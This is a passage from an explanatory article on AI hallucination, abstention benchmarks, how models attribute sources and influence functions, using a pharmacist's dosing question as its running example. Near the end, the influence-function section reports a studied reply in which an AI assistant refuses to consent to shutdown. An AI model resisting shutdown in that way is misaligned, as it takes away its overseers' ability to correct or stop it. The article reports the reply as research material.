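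The arithmetic works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. (The theorem on pretraining used a weaker condition of the same kind.) Suppose a model is 80 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model will answer because its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points a question, but it will actually lose an average of 0.6. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly with zero confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but it would mislead anyone who ignored the confidence figure.

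In a February 2026 test of how scoring affects a simple safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This cut GPT-5's errors from about 44 percent of questions to 14 percent, but its accuracy also fell, from 49 to 42 percent, because some of the discarded answers were right. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to leave the safeguard out. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question, which would give a developer reason to adopt it.

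When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because it used a different safeguard. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

Stating the rule also helped without any safeguard. With a one-point penalty, including the rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. Developers have since released stronger models, but the test shows that a model can remain badly overconfident even when told to be careful.

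Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty for errors. The pharmacist will ask about the dose without adding that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question. The scoring also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It has no category for a reply that gives a likely dose and identifies which part of it to check, which may be the most useful reply a model can offer.

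### A test that subtracts points for errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark on similar principles for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its questions cover six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The benchmark grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model cannot be certain without a reliable source as not attempted.

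The models have no documents or web search, so the test measures parametric knowledge. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions, then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

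hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and applies a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one.

When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. A program that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 percent respectively. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

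The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected or clarified others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

Even so, the best models have improved greatly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the December 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 percent. It gave a partial answer or abstained on the remaining 9 percent or so.

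These counts imply a hallucination rate of about 57 percent (120 out of 210), meaning that when Fable 5.2 cannot answer a question correctly, it guesses more often than not. The rate does not mean that more than half of the model's answers are false. Of the 910 questions to which it gives a fully right or a wrong answer, it gets 87 percent right.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. Kalai and colleagues explain why ignorance can make abstaining easier. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

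The hallucination rate is also an awkward target for developers because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to ten of the questions on which it now abstains, and made no new errors. It would then have 120 wrong answers among the 200 questions it did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 60 percent. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. The ten extra right answers would therefore slightly lower the combined contribution of these two measures, from 10.04 points to 10.00. The net score would rise by one point.

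### Choosing between a knowledgeable model and a cautious one

Google's Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less often. Its hallucination rate on v1.1 is 4 percent, about the same as that of its sister model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon led the benchmark in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent on the original version. The fall from 15 percent to 4 shows how much the rate can depend on the questions. Part of the fall may come from the corrections, since a faulty reference answer can cause a right answer to be counted as a hallucination.

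To compare Argon with Fable 5.2 on the new questions, we can assume that Argon's accuracy is 48 percent, slightly below its earlier result. It would then fail to answer 520 of every 1,000 questions correctly, and about 21 of those (4 percent) would be wrong answers.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (at 48 percent accuracy) | 480 | 21 | 499 |

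Fable 5.2 gives 310 more right answers than Argon and 99 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful when 310 = 99*L*, so *L* is about 3.1. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if *L* is lower than that, and Argon if it is higher. The result does not depend much on the assumed accuracy, since 45 percent would give 3.5 and 50 percent would give 2.9. A penalty of 3.1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.76, which is also the share of Fable 5.2's additional answers that are right.

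The break-even point can differ for another pair of models. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63 percent and a hallucination rate of 51 percent, which means about 630 right answers and 190 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Argon had 500 right and 75 wrong. Their net scores were almost identical, at 43 and 42, and Argon becomes the better choice once the penalty for a wrong answer is slightly larger than the credit for a right one.

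For a dose that goes straight to a patient, an error surely does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which favours Argon. If the pharmacist will look up every figure anyway, a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes, and the 310 additional right answers could easily outweigh 99 false leads. This assumes that the pharmacist does check. It also assumes that neither model would behave differently if told the penalty, whereas the SimpleQA experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 might abstain more. Google initially released Argon only to selected users, so not everyone has been able to choose between the two.

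### A published rate that changed in an afternoon

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can look very different. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement for Fortune. The first copies listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for Astra on an internal OpenAI test. By 5:20 that afternoon the listed rate was 2 percent, and the rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. Both figures were back to their original values by the following evening.

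OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and how it is run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. That variation is small for a score of 80 percent, but it is as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, noted that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether the difference between 2 and 4.2 percent could be due to chance, which is easily possible with 100 items but almost certainly not with several thousand.

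The 4.2 percent is also hard to reconcile with the 51 percent that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model later that month. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since Artificial Analysis selects difficult ones. Part may come from a different denominator, since Astra's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience were about 19 percent of all questions. A buyer comparing two models by their developers' published rates could be comparing different quantities.

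### What a model registers about its own knowledge

A model can abstain at the right times only if something inside it indicates whether it has the fact. Researchers have found such a signal in models' internal activity, but it is imperfect.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied *features* in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that the model declines to answer by default. Features that push it towards saying it cannot answer are normally active when someone asks a question, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features were active and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, those features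 were inactive and it declined to answer. The model made up an answer about Batkin when the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The researchers suggest that the familiar name suppressed the default refusal even though the model could not recall what he had written. Specialist questions often ask for details about something a model recognises only by name. A model may well have seen the name of the pharmacist's drug often enough to recognise it without having learned how to adjust the dose in kidney failure.

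*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports similar signals in Google's open Gemma 2 models. Some internal features responded to films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could answer questions about, and others responded to those it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat version refuse questions about famous subjects, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about obscure ones. The researchers had identified these features in the base model, so later training seems to have taught the chat version to refuse by using a signal that pretraining had already produced.

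In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on such signals in a model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. All three studies used models that are now old or fairly small. The methods also need access to the model's internals, so the pharmacist, who sees only the text of the answer, cannot apply them.

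### Invented facts and obscure ones

If recognising a name suppresses refusal, a model should be more likely to guess about something it has seen a few times than about something that does not exist. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, separate from their main benchmark. For art and research, they wrote the same kinds of question about made-up items and about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, one question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which does not exist.

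The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves a faint trace that is enough to prompt an answer but too little to get it right. This fits the account of familiar names, although the researchers did not look inside the models. They also link the pattern to the incentive to guess, since a question about a real painting has an answer that the model might guess correctly. The invented titles may also simply have sounded made up. With 50 questions in each group, the experiment is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact difference.

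Fan and colleagues also compared models that do and do not reason at length before answering. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, especially about obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Longer reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model abstain more often.

Before relying on an AI system, professionals would therefore do better to test it on obscure facts they have already looked up than on invented ones. A hospital might ask about a drug that does not exist and be reassured when the system declines to answer. But its pharmacists will ask about real drugs that the hospital seldom uses, and a model is more likely to guess about those.

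### Asking the same question again

Someone without access to a model's internals can still ask it the same question several times, since guesses tend to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled several answers to a question and grouped them by meaning, using a language model to judge whether each answer implied the other. "Give half the usual dose" and "reduce the dose by 50 percent" would thus fall into one group despite the different wording. They then calculated the entropy of the groups,

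H = −Σ q ln q

where *q* is the probability of each group, which one can estimate as its share of the answers. Suppose the pharmacist asks ten times, and five answers recommend half the usual dose, three recommend a quarter, and two recommend no change. The entropy is about 1.03. If all ten agree it is zero, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. A high value is a warning that the model is probably guessing.

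The method was an important advance at the time because it needs neither the correct answer nor any training examples. The models Farquhar and colleagues tested are now old, but the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried in 2026 is a simple, related method. Farquhar and colleagues aimed theirs only at arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and called these errors *confabulations*. Kim, Gal and colleagues later used that word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists through every rephrasing.

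Repeating a question cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. If most of the training text gives an outdated dose, the model may recommend it ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. The model may also settle on one wrong guess for no obvious reason. On SimpleQA, after the models had abstained wherever their two answers disagreed, Gemini 3 Pro was still wrong on about 9 percent of all the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 20 percent. In nearly all of those cases, the model had given the same wrong answer twice. More repetitions would catch some of these errors, but the pharmacist needs evidence from outside the model to catch the rest.

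## What it means for a recommendation to have a source

The "source" of a model's recommendation can mean three things. A *supporting source* gives evidence for the recommendation, whether or not the model was trained on it. A *contributing source* is a training document that made the model more likely to produce the recommendation. The *cited source* is the document the model names.

All three can differ in the pharmacist's case. Suppose the model recommends half the usual dose, and the manufacturer's current dosing table gives the same dose. The manufacturer published that table after the model's training ended, so it supports the answer but cannot have influenced it. The model produced the figure because its training text included pages about similar drugs and some lecture notes copied from an older table. The article it names is a real trial of the drug, but the trial excluded patients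 with kidney failure and gives no dose for them. A pharmacist who looks up the article will find no support for the advice, even though it is right.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the search for supporting sources *corroborative attribution* and the search for contributing sources *contributive attribution*. Corroboration compares a claim with a document. A strict test requires the same words, while looser tests accept a claim that paraphrases the document or follows logically from it. The result does not depend on the model, since a table that corroborates a dose does so whoever recommended it. A document can be on the right topic without corroborating the claim. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, in *DataDignity*, test this with "anti-documents", which stay close to the topic of an invented encyclopaedia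 article but omit the facts that answer the question. A real-life equivalent would be a long page about the pharmacist's drug that never mentions the kidneys.

A document's contribution to an answer depends on how a model trained on all the data differs from one trained without that document. Worledge and colleagues describe two measures of this difference, which are how much the penalty on the original answer would change and whether the second model's answer would still make the same claim. Suppose the original answer gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. By the second measure, a document contributed to that claim if the answer without it would have been "at least 3,000 kilometres". It did not contribute if the answer would have been "3,475,000 metres", because the claim is the same. Retraining a large model for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate contributions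 with methods such as influence functions.

Neither kind of source can replace the other. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for finding influential documents sometimes pick out ones unrelated to the content of the answer, and these would be useless as evidence. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a close resemblance between an answer and a document does not show that the model relied on that document.

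### Why a model cannot reliably name its training documents

The argument concerns answers from parametric knowledge, and it has four premises:

1. Training changes weights that all the documents share, and keeps no record of which document changed what.
2. Developers do not usually train a model to recall which document a fact came from.
3. Many documents jointly contribute to most answers.
4. A model's account of its source is itself generated text.

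*Shared weights.* Developers usually update a model on a batch of examples at a time. In the simplest method,

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)/B

where B is the number of examples in the batch, η is the size of the step, and each g is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty on one example. Only the average affects the weights. If one document pushes a weight up by 3 and another pushes it down by 1, the average is an increase of 1, exactly as if both had pushed it up by 1. The next batch starts from the new weights, so a document's effect also depends on everything that came before it. A developer who kept the training data and saved copies of the model along the way could estimate some of these effects, but the finished weights contain no list of documents.

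Developers can partly address this through a model's design. Wührl and colleagues describe an architecture in which separate parts of a model, called experts, each train on an isolated dataset from a known owner. Another component decides which experts to use for each answer, and its choices indicate whose data contributed, but not which document. If one expert had trained on a medical publisher's whole catalogue, the pharmacist would learn the publisher's name but not which guideline the dose came from.

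*Document identity.* Famous texts are an exception to this premise. Models can easily identify "To be, or not to be" as a line from *Hamlet*, because many pages print the line beside the title. The results of Zhong and colleagues fit this explanation, since models identified authors far more accurately for much-cited papers than for obscure ones. A model can learn a title or an author's name, like any other fact, if its training text repeats it often enough.

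A model that correctly attributes a line to Hamlet may have learned it mainly from websites that collect quotations. In that case, it names the line's origin but not the documents it learned the line from. A model can seldom name even the origin of a specialist recommendation, because few pages state both the recommendation, such as a rare drug's adjusted dose, and the document that established it.

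Suppose ten hospital websites give the same dose. Removing any one of them from the training data might leave the model's answer unchanged, even though removing all ten could change it. Testing whether the claim survives each removal would therefore suggest that none of them contributed. Measuring the change in the penalty may help, because it can give each page a small share of the influence, but the pharmacist would then receive a long list of minor contributors instead of a source.

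Most of this difficulty disappears when a fact appears in only one training document. But Kandpal and colleagues found that models do much worse on facts with few relevant documents, so the answers most likely to have a single main source are also the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. Even when a fact comes from one document, the model learned its general pharmacology from many others.

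If a pharmacist asks a model where its recommended dose came from, the model predicts a reply token by token, just as it predicted the dose. Answers generated this way are often correct, but ordinary training gives a model many opportunities to learn which dose goes with a drug and almost none to learn which document it learned that dose from. It can usually offer, at most, a document that people often cite for the claim.

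Retrieval is a partial exception because the system can log the pages it fetched. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) caution in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that there is no guarantee the model relied on those pages. The model could, for example, fetch the correct dosing table and still take the dose from its weights.

Of the four premises, the one about document identity matters most. A model can learn the capital of France despite its shared weights and generated text, so these would not stop it from learning where its facts came from if training taught it that. Khalifa and colleagues have tried to train models to do this.

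### Training a model to cite its documents

Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing*, distinguish methods that embed identifiers in the data before training from methods that infer the origin of an answer afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues used identifiers. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100,000 artificial documents. Each document combined facts about two to four invented people, such as one person's employer and another's birthday, and each fact appeared in only one document. They built each document's identifier from the people's surnames, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

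The researchers then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and give the identifier of a supporting document. They trained it on questions about half of the documents and tested it on questions about the other half, whose identifiers it had encountered only in pretraining. To succeed, it had to connect a fact with a document without practising on questions about that document.

Putting the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of each document, gave poor results. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model associated the identifier with the whole document instead of with individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. They also tried replacing the surname codes with random eight-digit numbers, again repeated after every sentence.

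| Type of identifier | Questions answered correctly | Right document ranked first, when the answer was correct | Both correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname code | 88.8% | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Random number | 95.9% | 39.8% | 38.2% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Even at its best, the model gave both the right answer and the right document for fewer than half the questions. That is still far better than chance, because there were 100,000 documents to choose from.

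A question about Lora Johnston gives away part of a surname code. To check whether the model was exploiting this, the researchers compared its ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The average overlap was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The random numbers are more convincing evidence, because they are unrelated to a document's contents and the model still did fairly well with them.

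Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A version that added less text put the identifier only at the end of the document and trained the model to follow its answer with the rest of the document and then the identifier. This also worked reasonably well and did less damage to the model's general ability, but it made answers longer. Training needed several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders, and documents with more facts were harder for the model to cite.

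The artificial data also made the task easier. Each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the main source the model had learned it from. In real training data, a model could learn to name a document that supports its answer even if it had learned the fact elsewhere. That might satisfy the pharmacist, but it would not show where the answer came from. The researchers also restricted the model to identifiers that existed in the training data, so the experiment does not show whether it would otherwise have invented identifiers.

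Other projects have taught models to cite without identifying everything the models learned from. Khalifa and colleagues describe Galactica, which learned to predict citations from those in scientific papers, and a version of PaLM that gave the address of a supporting Wikipedia page with each answer. To scale up their own method, they suggest reserving identifiers for reliable sources. In medicine, these might be official drug labels and clinical guidelines. But Wührl and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attribution was still largely unsolved and that commercial services did not disclose their training data.

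### What introspection could add

A model might also be able to *introspect*, meaning report accurately on its own internal processes, but work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a reason for caution. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Written text often explains addition this way, but the explanation did not match what the researchers found inside the model. Similarly, a model asked for a source could produce the kind of article that people usually cite for such a dose.

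That model is now old, and later ones may describe their own processing more accurately. Even an accurate description would not be enough to identify a training document. A model's activity while it answers may show that it recognises the drug's name or is combining two facts, but the documents changed its weights months earlier, and the weights don't record which documents changed them.

Introspection could still help the pharmacist if the model could distinguish recalling a specific figure from estimating one based on similar drugs. The model could then indicate which it had done, and the pharmacist would know how carefully to check. People also forget the contributing sources of what they know. Few pharmacists could name the lecture or textbook that taught them how the kidneys clear a particular drug, but they know where to look up a supporting source.

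### Justification, credit and responsibility

The source someone needs depends on what they will use it for. To *justify* a claim, they need a source that supports it. The pharmacist wants a reliable, current document that gives the right dose for patients like this one, whether or not the model trained on it. One document may not be enough. Worledge and colleagues point out that a claim about how well a drug works might require all the relevant studies, since a single favourable trial can be misleading.

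*Credit* can mean payment or recognition. Wührl and colleagues contrast fiction writers, who may allow training on their books only if paid, with academics, who may let models use their papers for free but depend on citations for their reputations. A company could pay a publisher through a blanket licence without tracing the sources of individual answers, but to pay authors according to their influence on those answers, it would need to know which sources contributed.

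Scholarly credit follows a different rule. A researcher who independently rediscovers a published method is still expected to cite whoever published it first. If the same rule applies to AI-generated work, the earlier author deserves a citation even if the paper was never in the training data. A perfect list of contributing sources could therefore omit someone who deserves credit. It could also include thousands of documents that helped the model learn ordinary grammar, which nobody would expect a bibliography to list.

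*Responsibility* requires a person or organisation that will answer for the claim. Contributing sources can help explain an error. If an outdated guideline led to the wrong dose, for instance, the developer could remove that guideline from the next training set. But the people who wrote it are not to blame if it was correct when they published it. Responsibility depends more on who offered the advice, who checked it and who decided to act on it.

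AI companies have tried to leave much of this responsibility with users. Wührl and colleagues report that Microsoft, in its terms for Copilot, described the product as being "for entertainment purposes only" and rejected responsibility for any copyright infringement by people using its output. Microsoft called this legacy wording and said it would update it, but it was unchanged in early May 2026. In a dispute with the German music association GEMA over song lyrics, OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that users were responsible for any infringement their prompts caused. These examples concern copyright, and a harmful dose would raise other legal questions, but naming a source would not settle who is liable in either case.

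### A correct proof without proper credit

A recent result in mathematical physics shows how much these purposes can differ. In 2026 OpenAI gave a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical theory to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. This theory is the basis of physicists' description of the strong force, which holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. The committee examined the proof and accepted it.

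*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 25, 2026) explains how the claim was checked. A computer can verify that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. This gave the claim about as strong a justification as a claim can have.

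In the same statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited", but they did not name that work. The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik reported in *Twórcy AI zainspirowani pracami polskiego matematyka* (2026) that two AI-assisted attempts on the problem, one of which an expert committee had approved, were based on methods the mathematician Tadeusz Bałaban developed in the 1980s.

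The missing credit does not affect whether the proof is correct. Specialists can see what is missing without OpenAI's training data, because they can recognise an earlier method by reading the construction. The model might have learned the method from the original papers, from later accounts of them or from material that people gave it. Under the usual scholarly rule, the original author deserves a citation in every case.

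First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) found the same gap across ten research problems. Mathematicians supplied problems whose solutions they had found but not published. About 30 expert referees then scored the AI solutions separately for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions (First Proof, 2026), so at least three of its correct solutions lacked adequate citations.

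ProofCouncil, a system that repeatedly uses Astra and several other models, solved nine problems and cited earlier work adequately in seven solutions. It cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Extra work when answering can evidently improve the citations without changing how the underlying model was trained. It does so by finding relevant earlier work, which may or may not be what the model learned from.

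Mathematicians have also tried to work out who should take responsibility for such results. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 survey replies, restates the long-standing norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Someone can now prompt an AI model for a proof they cannot follow, so a person who produces an argument may be unable to meet this norm. In the Yang–Mills case, a named company made the claim and five named experts reported on it, so people at least knew whom to question.

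The pharmacist who approves a dose takes on a similar responsibility with much less help. No computer program can prove that half the usual dose is right for a patient with kidney failure. Judging the dose requires evidence from pharmacology and from other patients, which the pharmacist normally has to find in a document.

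## Tracing an answer to its training data from outside the model

A developer who has kept the training data can use *training data attribution* methods to estimate which training documents contributed to an answer, rather than rely on the model's own account of where it came from. For the pharmacist's question, such a method might identify the old lecture notes and the pages about similar drugs that led the model to recommend half the usual dose.

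### Retraining without a document

The ideal test is to retrain the model without one document and see whether the answer becomes much less likely. Each document needs its own training run, which is too expensive for a large model. The English part of C4, a public collection of web text, has 365 million passages, so testing each one would take 365 million runs. Removing one document at a time can also miss the influence of documents that repeat the same fact. A fairer method would average a document's effect over every subset of the training data, but even 30 documents have more than a billion subsets.

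### Estimating the effect without retraining

An *influence function* uses only the finished model to estimate what retraining would do. Hampel developed the idea in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models anyone had studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

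Suppose that training has found the weights that give the lowest average penalty over N documents. At that lowest point, the average penalty has zero slope for every weight. The developer now gives one document slightly more importance by adding ε times its penalty to the average. The estimate follows in three steps:

1. The document pulls on the weights with a force of ε∇L(document). Here ∇L(document) is the *gradient*, a list showing how the penalty on that document changes as each weight changes.
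2. The other documents resist. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the slope of the average penalty changes from zero to about HΔ. H is the *Hessian*, a table showing how the slope for each weight changes when any weight moves. The weights settle where the two forces cancel, so HΔ = −ε∇L(document), and Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(document).
3. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the penalty on the model's answer gives the change in that penalty, which is ε times

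−∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

This last expression is the document's influence on the answer. Adding one more copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N. A negative influence means the document lowers the penalty on the answer, making the answer more likely.

An example model has only two weights. They do not interact, so the Hessian H is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.5, and the diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 0.25 and 2. The gradient for the answer is (2, 1), and there are 1,000 training documents.

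| Document | Gradient | Influence on the answer | Change in penalty from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | −(2 × 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 2 × 1) = −4 | −0.0040 |
| B | (1, 3) | −(2 × 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 3) = −6.5 | −0.0065 |
| C | (−2, 0) | −(2 × 0.25 × −2 + 1 × 2 × 0) = 1 | +0.0010 |

Another copy of document B would make the answer about 0.65 percent more likely, while another copy of document C would make it slightly less likely. Document B has more influence than document A because B mainly affects the second weight, which changes easily, while A mainly affects the first, which the other documents strongly constrain. The Hessian accounts for this difference. Without it, A would look more influential, because its gradient has a larger dot product with the answer's gradient (9 against 5).

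### From two weights to 52 billion

The number of entries in a model's Hessian is the square of its number of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 sextillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers avoided writing out the Hessian by using an iterative calculation that could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead treated the model's layers as independent and built each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each table has a million entries, compared with a trillion for the layer's full part of the Hessian. This method, called EK-FAC, was about as accurate as the older one and much faster.

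They took other shortcuts too, searching only a fraction of the training text and analysing only one type of layer. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives an idea of how much the second shortcut reduces accuracy. In a model with fewer than two million weights, leaving out the attention layers lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper's method also traces a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data, whereas Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models.

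A more basic problem is that real training does not meet the derivation's assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the penalty reaches its lowest point, and a large model has many sets of weights that are equally good. Several studies have found that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated instead how the model would change if it learned from the document while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They checked that their calculation estimated this change accurately, but not how well the change describes what happens in training.

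The researchers examined a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer tries to persuade its crew to stay. Larger models seem to draw on documents with related ideas, which a search for shared words would miss.

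Influence was also spread over many texts. A training text had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. A dosing table that lists the reduced dose before the drugs it applies to might therefore have had little influence on the pharmacist's answer, even though it supports that answer.

### Influential documents often do not state the fact

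Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues extended the search to a model's entire pretraining data in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the 160 billion tokens of English C4. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each of the 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers and scales every gradient to the same length, so that long passages do not dominate. It then compares the gradient for an answer with all of them.

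The researchers tested the method on 5,415 simple facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They compared it with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and with Gecko, which compares meanings. Neither search method uses the model that gave the answer.

They scored each method by how often its top ten passages included one that stated the fact, as judged by another language model. They also measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose when they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage the method had found.

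| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Plain text search found supporting passages much better than TrackStar did, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that changed the model. Poor search results cannot explain that advantage, because in a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those that the dataset listed as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for TrackStar's choices.

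Some of the influential passages show how a model can reach an answer without a supporting source. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The researchers suggest that the model guesses in such cases from the association between names and nationalities. Other passages were noise. When the model was asked where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

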